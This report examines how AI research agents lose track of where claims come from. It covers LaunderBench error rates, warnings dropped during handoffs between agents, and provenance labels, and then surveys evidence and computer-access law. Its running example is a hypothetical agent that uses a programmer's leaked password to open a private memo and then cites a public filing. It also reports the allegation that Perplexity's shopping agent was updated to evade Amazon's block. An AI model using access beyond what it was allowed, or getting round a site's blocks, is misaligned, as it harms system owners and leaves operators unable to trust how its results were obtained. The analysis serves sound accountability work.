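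| Model | Weak-origin claims presented as established | Controls presented as established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |
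| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |

Sonnet's lower figure for the controls is partly an artefact. In 13 cases it flagged the invented pages' placeholder web addresses, and with a plainer prompt it accepted 94 of the 96.

The six models with the highest error rates made much the same mistake as taking a naive majority vote. When they presented a weak claim as established, they appealed to agreement among several sources in 79% of their answers. The arrangement of the citations also affected GPT-4.1, which accepted 33 of 34 weak claims when the pages cited one another in a chain, but only 7 of 33 when every page cited the origin directly.

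Jiao and colleagues also added an editor's note to one page, stating that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source. The error rate then fell to 4% or less for every model. Even the worst models could follow an explicit warning, but without one they seldom worked out that the figure was poorly supported.

### When only the citations change

The low error rates in the table could mean that a model followed the citations back to one page, or only that it relied on the blogger's admission of guessing. To tell these explanations apart, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of page sets in the same neutral style. The two sets in each pair differed in only two citations, so that all the pages in one set went back to a single registry entry, while those in the other went back to two independent entries.

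| Model | One origin: presented as established | Two origins: presented as established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The other six models did no better with one origin than with two. Four presented nearly everything as established, and the two Qwen models accepted slightly more claims with one origin than with two, though the difference could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested separately, did respond strongly to the citations, with figures of 18 for one origin and 99 for two.

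Haiku's and Sonnet's results here are the most surprising, because the two models almost never accepted a weak claim in the main test. In that test, they were apparently reacting to the wording of the weak page. In a further version, the root pages described their figures as personal guesses, and no model presented more than 4 of 100 claims as established, whether there was one origin or two. A weak page would be harder for Haiku and Sonnet to spot if its wording didn't reveal the weakness.

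The test doesn't prove that the other models ignored citations altogether. A single registry entry might reasonably be enough evidence for a melting point, and a model that applied that standard would accept both versions. Opus may be too strict, since it accepted only half of the claims with two independent entries.

An agent on the open web may never see the weak page. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini accepted 2 weak claims when the page with the original caveat was among the results and 23 when it was missing. Haiku accepted 0 and 5, respectively. When the team ran an open-source research agent on simulated search results, the agent never retrieved the weak page, although the text it collected still contained references to it.

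### How far the results apply

The error rates in LaunderBench are not estimates of how often models err in real research. Jiao and colleagues had Claude Opus write the main scenarios, and when o3 or Gemini wrote them instead, the average rate for the five worst commercial models fell from 67% to 39% or less, though the same commercial models did well and the same ones did badly. Several of the twelve models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were also about two years old when tested in mid-2026. Old, cheap models still matter if developers use them as sub-agents, but the results for GPT-4o-mini are a poor guide to how a leading research product would perform.

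Web pages often copy without a citation, so an agent has to infer the connection. Quotations and links are direct evidence of copying, publication dates suggest which page copied the other, and similar wording can help when there is no link. Any of these can be missing or misleading. LaunderBench lists every citation, which probably makes the task easier than it would be on the web.

A small check on real cases gave results similar to the main test. The team collected 20 false or unsupported stories that had spread by copying, such as the "Brazilian aardvark", a made-up nickname for the coati. Given only pages that repeated the stories, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 as established and Opus presented one. For ten of the stories, the team then added the old, unsourced Wikipedia revision in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still accepted seven, treating the revision as one more source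 that agreed. Opus accepted none, though in at least some cases it had already learned in training that the story was false. For six of those ten stories, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had taken the claim from Wikipedia.

### What gets lost between agents

A claim can also lose its origin without any copying between web pages. In a system with several agents, the lead agent often sees only a sub-agent's summary. Suppose a sub-agent reads an anonymous forum post guessing that a plant will close on 30 June, and reports, "The plant will close on 30 June." The lead agent receives this sentence as a tool result, in the same form as a figure from a database.

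Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, define semantic laundering as what happens when a system treats a poorly supported claim as well supported after it crosses a boundary such as a tool call, although nobody has added a new observation or a validated step of reasoning. In their example, an agent consults a "risk expert" tool that is really a second language model, and it replies "High risk". The harness adds the reply to the agent's prompt as a tool result, and the agent treats it as evidence for its recommendation, even though neither model has observed anything new.

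They propose that harnesses record what kind of tool produced each result. A database query or sensor reading would count as an observation, as would the output of a program that sorts or filters observations. Text from a language model would not, however capable the model. They also present a theorem that agents will inevitably end up supporting their own claims if a harness accepts every tool result as an observation and lets model-written claims affect how much the system trusts other claims.

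Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and they report no experiment measuring how often the problem occurs or how much harm it does. A second model can also be useful without observing anything, for instance by spotting an arithmetic error that anyone can then confirm. Still, the practical advice is sound, because an agent that cannot distinguish a database record from another model's opinion is unlikely to weigh them properly.

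Labels for tools would not solve the problem of repetition. A web search counts as an observation, but the agent observes only that a page contains a claim. If five searches returned five copies of the same claim, all five would be correctly labeled as observations. An agent needs to know both what kind of tool supplied a result and where its content came from.

Summaries can omit a clear warning that a claim is unverified. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave models notes to rewrite that included another agent's claim that an action was authorised, marked as unverified. Two other models then judged whether the claim was still marked as unverified after rewriting. The warning was missing from 10–13% of 60 summaries. It was missing from 36% to 90% of shorter notes written for an agent's memory, depending on which of five small downloadable models wrote them.

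These models are much smaller than those behind commercial research products, and the notes were about permissions, not facts from the web. The repeated loss is still a concern for long tasks. If each handoff had an independent 12% chance of losing the warning, about a third of warnings would be gone after three handoffs.

A harness can avoid some of this loss by storing the origin outside the text that a model rewrites. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compared how nine coding agents shorten their conversations, and found that each message's origin was preserved when it was kept in a separate field, but not when the conversation was flattened to plain text.

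### Passing on a label

A separate field is useful only if somebody fills it in correctly. Jiao and colleagues found that many models could identify a weak origin when asked directly, but didn't use that knowledge in an ordinary answer. GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of the 100 weak-origin cases, yet had presented 72 of the same claims as established.

More information about the citations did not necessarily help. In 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini still accepted 22 weak claims after receiving a map of which page cited which. It accepted none when told instead that the claim came from a single unverified origin or from circular reporting.

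They then tested a handoff between two steps. One model read the pages and wrote a short briefing. A second step wrote the answer from the briefing alone, as a lead agent might do with a sub-agent's summary. In some runs the briefing came with a label in a separate field, stating whether the claim had independent primary sources, a single unverified origin or circular reporting behind it. This table gives the number of weak-origin claims, out of 100, that each model presented as established:

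| Model writing the answer | Own briefing, no label | Own briefing and own label | Briefing and label from Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

The models' own labels helped only to the extent that they were correct. GPT-4o-mini's label identified a weak origin in 23 cases, so the model gained little from it. With Opus's labels, the four models also accepted all 96 controls, so they had not simply become more cautious.

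A fixed English sentence with the same content worked as well as a label in a special data format. Asking Opus to explain the origin in its own words also prevented every error on the weak claims, but the models then accepted only 344 of 384 control answers because Opus sometimes added its own doubts. Passing on the verdict unchanged seems to matter most.

Answering models follow a wrong label just as reliably. When Jiao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write the labels, it wrongly marked 41 of the 100 weak-origin claims as having independent sources. The four answering models presented these claims as established in 159 of 164 answers, but made no errors in the 236 answers where the label was right. They were following an instruction they could not check, because they never saw the pages.

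Developers would still have to adapt the scheme for real reports. Its original labels had no option for one sound source that other pages repeat, such as the stock exchange filing if five newspapers had reported on it. The researchers have since added a count of independent sources. They also tested the scheme on only one claim at a time, but a research report may contain dozens, each needing its own label.

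A label is an inferred link even if the harness preserves it perfectly, because the model that judged the sources could have been wrong. Checking the label later would require the name of that model and the pages it read.

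## How does the law treat illegally obtained information?

The agent in the plant example got the memo with a password that a programmer had left in a public file. Whether using the password was illegal depends on the law governing access to computers. Even if it was, the memo is still accurate, and so is the filing that the agent found because of it, but legal systems differ on whether anyone may use either document.

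US criminal courts sometimes exclude evidence because of how the police got it, even when it is plainly true. English courts used to admit almost anything relevant, but now ask whether using it would make the trial unfair. Most of these rules apply only in court, so the analyst couldn't use them to decide what to put in a report. But judges have spent more than a century deciding which facts about the history of a piece of evidence should matter, and anyone designing an acquisition record can learn from their decisions.

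### The exclusionary rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and police usually need a warrant from a judge to search a home. The amendment doesn't specify what should happen to evidence from an illegal search. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors couldn't use letters that officers had taken from a man's home without a warrant. *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) extended this exclusionary rule to state courts.

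The rule also covers what officers learn from the items they take, because otherwise it would be easy to evade. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers illegally seized a company's papers and copied them. A judge ordered the government to return the originals, so prosecutors used what they had learned to demand them again by subpoena. The Supreme Court didn't allow this. Justice Holmes wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all", but that prosecutors could still prove the same facts with knowledge from an independent source.

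*Nardone v. United States* (1939), a wiretapping case, gave evidence derived from illegally obtained information its usual name, "fruit of the poisonous tree". Under the ruling, defendants who show that officers tapped their phones illegally must get a chance to prove that a substantial part of the case against them came from the taps. The government can then try to show that its evidence had an independent origin.

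*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) shows how far the rule reaches. Drug agents broke into James Toy's home without adequate grounds. Toy told them about Johnny Yee, who gave them heroin and named both Toy and Wong Sun as his suppliers. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors couldn't use Toy's statement or the heroin against Toy, because agents had obtained both "by exploitation of that illegality". Wong Sun's arrest was illegal too, but he went home and returned voluntarily several days later to make a statement. That statement was admissible because its connection with the arrest had become so weak. The heroin was also admissible against Wong Sun, because the agents had not violated his privacy to get it.

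Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence mainly to deter police from breaking the law, but doing so can let guilty people go free. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, complained in 1926 that the criminal goes free "because the constable has blundered". Courts have therefore limited the rule. It generally doesn't apply in civil cases, and prosecutors may use some excluded evidence to challenge a defendant's own testimony. A single label such as "tainted" would be too crude even for a US court, because whether an item can be used may depend on whom it is used against and for what purpose.

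### When courts admit the evidence anyway

In 1983 federal agents watching a suspected drug dealer, Michael Murray, forced their way into a Boston warehouse and saw bales wrapped in burlap. They left the bales alone and applied for a warrant without mentioning what they had done. About eight hours after the break-in, they returned with the warrant and seized 270 bales of marijuana.

In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that evidence agents first saw during an illegal entry is admissible if a later search under a warrant is "a genuinely independent source" of it. The later search would not be independent if what the agents saw had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if they had told the magistrate about it and this had affected the decision to issue the warrant. The trial judge had not explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant without the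 illegal entry, so the Supreme Court sent the case back for a decision on that point.

Justice Marshall, dissenting, wanted stricter proof of independence, such as evidence that the agents had applied for the warrant before they went in. Otherwise, officers could search first and later claim they had always planned to get a warrant. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that an officer with good grounds for a warrant would be foolish to risk all the evidence by breaking in. He added that judges need not accept officers' assurances if the facts make them implausible. Marshall's concern seems justified, because a judge can rarely verify what officers intended before they broke in.

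In Murray's case, the police found the evidence a second time. A related exception, inevitable discovery, requires only that they would have found it anyway. *Nix v. Williams* (1984) arose from the murder of a ten-year-old girl in Iowa. Detectives driving the suspect across the state got him talking without his lawyer, and he led them to the body. About 200 volunteers had been searching for it, but they stopped when he agreed to help. The nearest team was two and a half miles from the body.

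Chief Justice Burger wrote that evidence of the body was admissible because the volunteers searching for it would have found it anyway. The prosecution has to show that such a discovery was more likely than not. The suspect's lawyers called the claim an after-the-fact rationalisation, but there was good evidence for it. The search organiser had divided maps of two counties into a grid and already had a map of the county where the body lay. The volunteers had been told to check culverts, and the body was next to one. Burger reasoned that the police should be in "the same, not a worse, position" as if they had obeyed the law. He also refused to require proof that the police had acted in good faith.

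Evidence can also be admissible even if the illegal act helped produce it, as long as the connection between the two is weak enough. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), a detective stopped a man who had just left a suspected drug house, without enough reason for the stop. The detective checked the man's name, found an outstanding arrest warrant for a traffic offence, arrested and searched him, and found methamphetamine. Courts consider how much time passed between the illegal act and the discovery of the evidence, whether anything important intervened, and how deliberate or flagrant the misconduct was. Only minutes had passed, which counted against admitting the evidence, but the Supreme Court majority thought that the warrant outweighed this and that the detective had merely been negligent. Justice Sotomayor objected that millions of Americans have outstanding warrants, so police could stop people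 illegally in the hope of finding one.

Lastly, courts often admit evidence if the police made an honest mistake. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers in Alabama arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn five months earlier without updating its computer records. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the drugs and gun that the officers found on him and in his truck. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's summary of the test in *State v. Gasper* (2026), courts exclude evidence only if the conduct was deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent, or if the negligence was recurring or systemic. By analogy, a company whose agent once used a password it shouldn't have would be in a better position than one that had seen this happen repeatedly and done nothing.

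Finding that a search was illegal often doesn't settle whether prosecutors can use the results, because under the good-faith exception courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith. In *Chatrie v. United States*, a warrant made Google hand over location data from phones near a robbed credit union. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the data because the police had acted in good faith. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that getting the data was a search, and left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, Justice Alito thought this pointless, since good faith supported the result either way.

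### Private searches

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private parties stole papers from a businessman's office and gave them to federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court let the government use the papers because no official had taken part in the theft.

The law treats a private person differently when they search on the government's behalf. In *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?*, a guide for police officers, Wallentine quotes the Supreme Court's 1989 test, which depends on "the degree of the Government's participation" in the private party's actions. If the analyst's agent had found evidence of a crime in the memo and the firm had passed it to the police, the Fourth Amendment probably wouldn't keep that evidence out of court, but it might if the police had asked the firm to send the agent in.

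Officials may also repeat a private search without a warrant, but they may not search further than the private party did. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called a drug agent. The agent could look inside because there was "a virtual certainty that nothing else of significance" was there. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake. The labels suggested that the films were obscene, and an employee held one up to the light but couldn't make out the pictures. The FBI then watched the films on a projector. This went beyond the private search, which had only let people guess what the films showed.

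### When a program does the searching

Technology companies scan enormous numbers of files for child sexual abuse material, usually by computing a hash of each upload and comparing it with the hashes of known images. Some scanning programs also match near copies, unlike the SHA-256 hashes that protect a log. When a program reports a match, the police officer who opens the file may be the first person to look at it. Courts disagree about whether the officer needs a warrant to open it.

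In *Gasper*, Snapchat's scanning program flagged a 16-second video. No one at Snapchat or at the national centre that receives such reports watched it, but a state analyst and then a detective did, without a warrant. The Wisconsin Supreme Court treated the scan as a private search. It held that the private-search doctrine doesn't require a human to have seen the evidence, and that the officials were virtually certain to find only what the scan had reported. Courthouse News reports that Justice Dallet, writing separately, thought the analyst had gone further than Snapchat because a match doesn't reveal what happens in the video. Dallet still agreed that the evidence should not be excluded.

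A federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion two months later in *United States v. Lowers* (Thacker, 2026). Google had flagged 156 files in one account, and its report stated which 31 its staff had opened. A Virginia detective then opened at least three files that the staff had not. The court held that this was an illegal search. It had no evidence of how often Google's program mistakenly matched two different files.

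The evidence was still admissible. The charges concerned other files, which police found months later on a North Carolina man's devices, after searching his parents' home, interviewing his father and obtaining his consent to search his phone. Thacker held that these events made the connection with the illegal search too weak to justify excluding the files. Thacker also called the detective's misconduct "anything but flagrant", in a passage quoted in Carolina Journal's *Court touts digital privacy rights, yet upholds NC child porn ruling*.

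Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, sided with Wisconsin. The officer in that case knew from Google's report that a person had once viewed and classified a file with the same hash. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, took the other view in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but admitted the evidence because the police reasonably believed they didn't need a warrant.

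| Case | Did opening the file exceed the company's search? | Why the court did not exclude the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Maher* (2024) | Yes | The police acted in good faith |
| *Gasper* (2026) | No | There was no illegal search |
| *Lowers* (2026) | Yes | The link to the later evidence was too weak |
| *Brillhart* (2026) | No | There was no illegal search |

Whether information was obtained illegally can still decide such a case. In 2021, another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out a conviction on similar facts. The Supreme Court could resolve the disagreement. Its docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists Gasper's request for review for the justices' conference of 28 September 2026.

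A hash match identifies one known file. A research agent's summary of an unfamiliar document is much less specific, and the agent may have misread it. Even a court that agreed with Wisconsin might therefore decide that an officer who opened the document had learned something new. Lawyers on either side would need to know exactly what the agent had opened and what it had reported to argue the point.

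### Courts that ask whether the trial is fair

English judges started from the opposite position to *Weeks*. In *Kuruma v The Queen* (1955), police at a roadblock in Kenya during the Mau Mau uprising searched a man and reported finding two rounds of ammunition, for which he faced the death penalty. The officers were too junior to search him under the emergency regulations, but the Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from British colonies, upheld his conviction. Lord Goddard wrote that if evidence is relevant, "the court is not concerned with how the evidence was obtained". A judge could still exclude evidence if applying the strict rules of admissibility would be unfair to the accused.

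Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 later gave judges in England and Wales a broader power to refuse prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. They must consider all the circumstances, "including the circumstances in which the evidence was obtained", so a breach of the law is one consideration among several. In *R v Khan* (1996), police had fixed a microphone to a house without statutory authority and recorded a visitor discussing a heroin deal. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the decision to admit the tape.

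Khan took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2000 that the police had violated his right to privacy but that his trial had been fair. The court followed its 1988 decision in *Schenk v. Switzerland*. Schenk had tried to hire a man to kill his wife, and the man had secretly recorded one of their phone calls and given the tape to the police. The court held that the European Convention guarantees a fair trial but leaves rules of evidence mainly to each country. It found Schenk's trial fair partly because he could challenge the tape's authenticity and the Swiss court had other evidence against him.

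The Convention treats torture differently, and a trial is always unfair if the court uses a statement obtained by torture. *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) was a harder case that somewhat resembled *Nix*. A police officer threatened a kidnapper with severe pain, and the kidnapper revealed where he had hidden a boy's body. The European court ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment but found the trial fair, because the German court had excluded his early statements and convicted him on a new confession he made at trial. The European court considered that this confession broke the causal chain between the threat and the conviction.

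The International Criminal Court tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and similar offences under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Article 69(7) covers evidence obtained by violating the treaty or internationally recognised human rights. Judges must exclude it if the violation "casts substantial doubt on the reliability of the evidence", or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. Torture and theft can lead to different results under the reliability test, because a person in pain may say anything, while stealing a memo doesn't make it less accurate.

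### Leaked and hacked documents

Companies and governments often settle disputes before private arbitrators, who have wide discretion over evidence. The International Bar Association's widely used rules, as revised in 2020, allow arbitrators to exclude illegally obtained evidence but don't require them to. One consideration is whether the party offering the evidence helped obtain it.

In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company offered as evidence papers that people working for it had taken from an office building's rubbish after repeatedly trespassing there. The arbitrators refused to consider the papers. In *Caratube v. Kazakhstan*, unknown hackers had already published many Kazakh government documents online. The company and the businessman suing the government wanted to use some of them as evidence. The arbitrators allowed this in 2015, except for confidential communications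 with lawyers.

A similar distinction protects publishers in the United States. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), somebody illegally recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union during a pay dispute. An activist found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to a radio host, who broadcast it. The host had reason to know the recording was illegal, but the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's free speech guarantee protected the broadcast because he had played no part in making the recording and the call dealt with a matter of public concern. Two of the six justices in the majority stressed that the ruling was narrow.

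The agent in the plant example is closer to Methanex than to the radio host because it logged in to the server itself. If a stranger had stolen the memo and posted it on a public website, an agent that found it there would be closer to the host. The memo's text would be the same in both cases, so only the acquisition record could show how the agent got it.

### Parallel construction

Investigators sometimes use evidence without revealing it through parallel construction, in which they build a second, lawful-looking basis for the case and leave the original source out of the record. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from wiretaps, informants and intelligence intercepts, and told agents to conceal where the tips had come from. A former agent said that agents would learn that a certain vehicle would be at a certain truck stop, then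 ask the state police to find an excuse to stop it and bring a drug dog. In court, the case would seem to begin with an ordinary traffic stop.

Officials defended the practice as a long-established way to protect informants and secret techniques. Their argument is reasonable, since an informant may be in danger if a defendant learns about the tip, and the drugs in the vehicle are real. US law also lets police stop a driver for a genuine traffic offence even if they have another motive. If the original tip was lawful, hiding it may not conceal any wrongdoing.

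Nobody outside the investigation can check whether the tip was obtained lawfully. A defendant who has never heard of a wiretap can't use the procedure in *Nardone* to challenge it. A judge who knows only about the traffic stop can't apply the test in *Murray*, because the judge doesn't know of any earlier search to compare it with. The concealed material might also contain something that helps the defence. The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep a source from the public, and sometimes from the defendant, but a much weaker reason to keep it from the judge, since US judges already review classified evidence in private.

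In *Murray*, the agents didn't tell the magistrate about the break-in, which helped the prosecution's claim that the warrant was independent of it. But the trial judge had to know about the break-in to decide whether this claim was true. Similarly, it may be sensible to keep a forbidden document away from the model that writes a research agent's report, but an investigator needs a record of the document.

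The report on the plant closure is structured like parallel construction, with the filing as the public basis and the memo as the hidden one. The agent need not have intended this, because an instruction to cite only public documents could lead to the same result, as could the rules against uncited claims.

### Did the memo prompt the search?

In the plant example, the test in *Murray* is whether the agent would have searched the exchange's archive if it had never opened the memo. The memo prompted the search, so the filing isn't an independent source. An investigator with only the log would have to work out what prompted the search.

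The wording of the search could help show whether the memo influenced it. If the agent searched the archive for "30 June" and had so far seen that date only in the memo, the memo almost certainly influenced the search. A search for the company's name and "closure" would reveal less, since the agent had been looking for news of a closure from the start. The best evidence of independence would be a record made before the agent opened the memo, such as a written plan that already included the archive. That would come close to what Marshall wanted from the police. The agent's later assurance that it had always meant to look there would deserve no more trust than a similar assurance from a police officer.

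Failing this test wouldn't rule out inevitable discovery. Instructions that required the agent to check stock exchange filings for every listed company would play the same role as the search grid in Iowa. Rerunning the task without the memo would also help, as Anthropic's rerun without the leaked test pages did, but success would be evidence only that the agent could have found the filing lawfully.

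An argument that the connection was weak would probably fail, because in the log imagined earlier, the agent searched the archive two minutes after opening the memo, and nothing in between broke the link. Good faith would depend on the contents of the file with the password and on what the people running the agent knew about how it usually behaved.

No court would exclude a public filing from an analyst's report, and the analyst could cite it whatever the answer. The legal analogy is more useful for deciding what else to do. If the firm wanted a source independent of the memo, it could give the original question to a new agent that had never received the memo or anything derived from it. If that agent found the filing, the firm would have the date from a search that didn't rely on the memo, but it would still have to deal with the first agent's use of the password.

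### The facts a court would ask for

The legal systems above give different answers, but their judges keep asking about the same few facts. For the plant example, these would be:

| Fact | Cases where it mattered | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Who obtained the item | *Methanex*, *Caratube* | Whether the agent logged in itself or found a copy that someone else had posted |
| On whose behalf | *Burdeau*, *Gasper* | Who gave the agent its task, and whether a public authority had asked for it |
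| With what knowledge | *Herring*, *Strieff* | What the password file said, and whether the operator knew of earlier incidents |
| What led to what | *Wong Sun*, *Murray*, *Nix* | Plans and searches from before and after the agent opened the memo |

A harness could automatically log most of the information in the first and last rows, though a court would also need proof that the log was genuine. The other two rows depend partly on people. A log of tool calls won't show that a government office requested the research unless someone recorded the request, and evidence of what an operator knew about earlier incidents is more likely to be in emails or incident reports. The agent's own knowledge is even harder to establish. The log can show that the model received a warning not to use the password, but courts have little experience deciding whether that means the model "knew" what the warning said.

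## What decides whether an agent was allowed to collect something?

Arguments about tainted evidence start from a finding that someone broke a rule to get it, but when an agent collects the evidence, it is often unclear which rule applies. Opening one document can raise questions about computer access, copyright, trade secrets and personal data, and each depends on a different fact about how the agent got the document. Most of the leading cases are American, and the two most relevant to AI agents are ongoing.

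### Passwords and public pages

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. Department policy forbade this, but his login gave him access to the database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the Act, because people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Using permitted access for a bad reason doesn't count as exceeding it. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it didn't decide whether a written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

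A year later, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit considered the case of hiQ, a company that used a program to copy public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The court thought the Act probably didn't apply. In a passage quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it wrote that public websites' "publicly available sections lack limitations on access". But a district judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 against it.

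A record therefore has to show whether a page required a login and, if so, whose login the agent used. The document server in the plant example did require one, and the agent used a programmer's. The password worked, but that probably wouldn't make the access authorized. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former recruiter whose associates had logged in to their old firm's database with a current employee's password. The employee had agreed to this, but the firm hadn't. The agent in the plant example didn't have even the programmer's agreement.

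### An agent inside a user's account

Identifying who is accessing a website is harder when an agent works inside its user's own account. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon. The user logs in and tells the Assistant what to find. The Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon also alleges that when it blocked Comet, Perplexity released an update to evade the block.

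Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. The strongest precedent on its side was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). As the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that a website can withdraw an outside company's access even if users have given that company their passwords. A company that continues after being told to stop by letter is accessing the site without authorisation. In March 2026 a district judge barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts.

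The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August, concluding that the user was the one accessing Amazon (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person, and they considered the Assistant only a tool. Perplexity does count as a person in law, but the judges reasoned that its servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions, while the browser on the user's machine requested the pages. According to PPC Land's account of Perplexity's appeal brief, Amazon's expert had conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com".

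McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September despite a further request from Amazon.

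According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. By late September the case was back in the district court, where logs showing what each computer did could matter as much as the legal arguments.

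The ruling may not protect many research agents. Deep-research products generally fetch pages from the provider's own servers, so the provider couldn't say that only the user's machine had contacted the site. A court might still regard the agent as the user's tool, but it would have to do so without one of the facts that helped Perplexity. A record should therefore show which machine sent each request and whose account it used.

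The Act also requires intent. At the hearing in June, one of the judges asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report on Stockopedia. If the agent in the plant example is only a tool, the analyst seems to be the person who accessed the document server. But the analyst asked only for a closing date, so perhaps nobody accessed the server intentionally. A court would probably view the case differently if the analyst had watched the agent find the password and told it to continue, so there is good reason to keep the user's instructions and approvals with the record.

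### Getting past a barrier

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, another US law, forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Reddit, the discussion site, relied on it in October 2025 when it sued Perplexity and three data companies. One of the data companies, SerpApi, sells results collected from Google's search pages. According to the legal blog Internet Cases, Google protects those pages with SearchGuard, a system that uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to tell people from programs. Reddit alleges that SerpApi got past the tests and that Perplexity used SerpApi's service to obtain Reddit posts.

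Reddit alleges in its complaint that it published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers included the post's contents within hours. If that is right, Perplexity must have got the text through Google.

Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued it couldn't be liable for merely buying scraped data. But in July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main claims proceed against both companies. He accepted that SearchGuard controls access to works online, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). He dismissed Reddit's state-law claims and a separate claim about technology that enables copying, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026).

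The ruling means only that Reddit's allegations, if true, could be a violation. Google did worse with a similar suit against SerpApi. According to Search Engine World's *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss*, the court in that case doubted that Google could use the law to protect search results that were mostly public facts and other people's material. Reddit could face the same problem, because its users generally keep the copyright in their posts.

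Research agents often get their search results from an outside supplier. The harness would then log an ordinary query to a paid service, even if the supplier had bypassed a barrier to answer it. The record therefore needs to name the supplier as well as the website, and the operator may have to ask the supplier how it got the page.

### Bought and pirated copies

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train its models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the printed ones were fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He also ruled that buying a book later didn't excuse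 having pirated it, although it might reduce the damages. Anthropic agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

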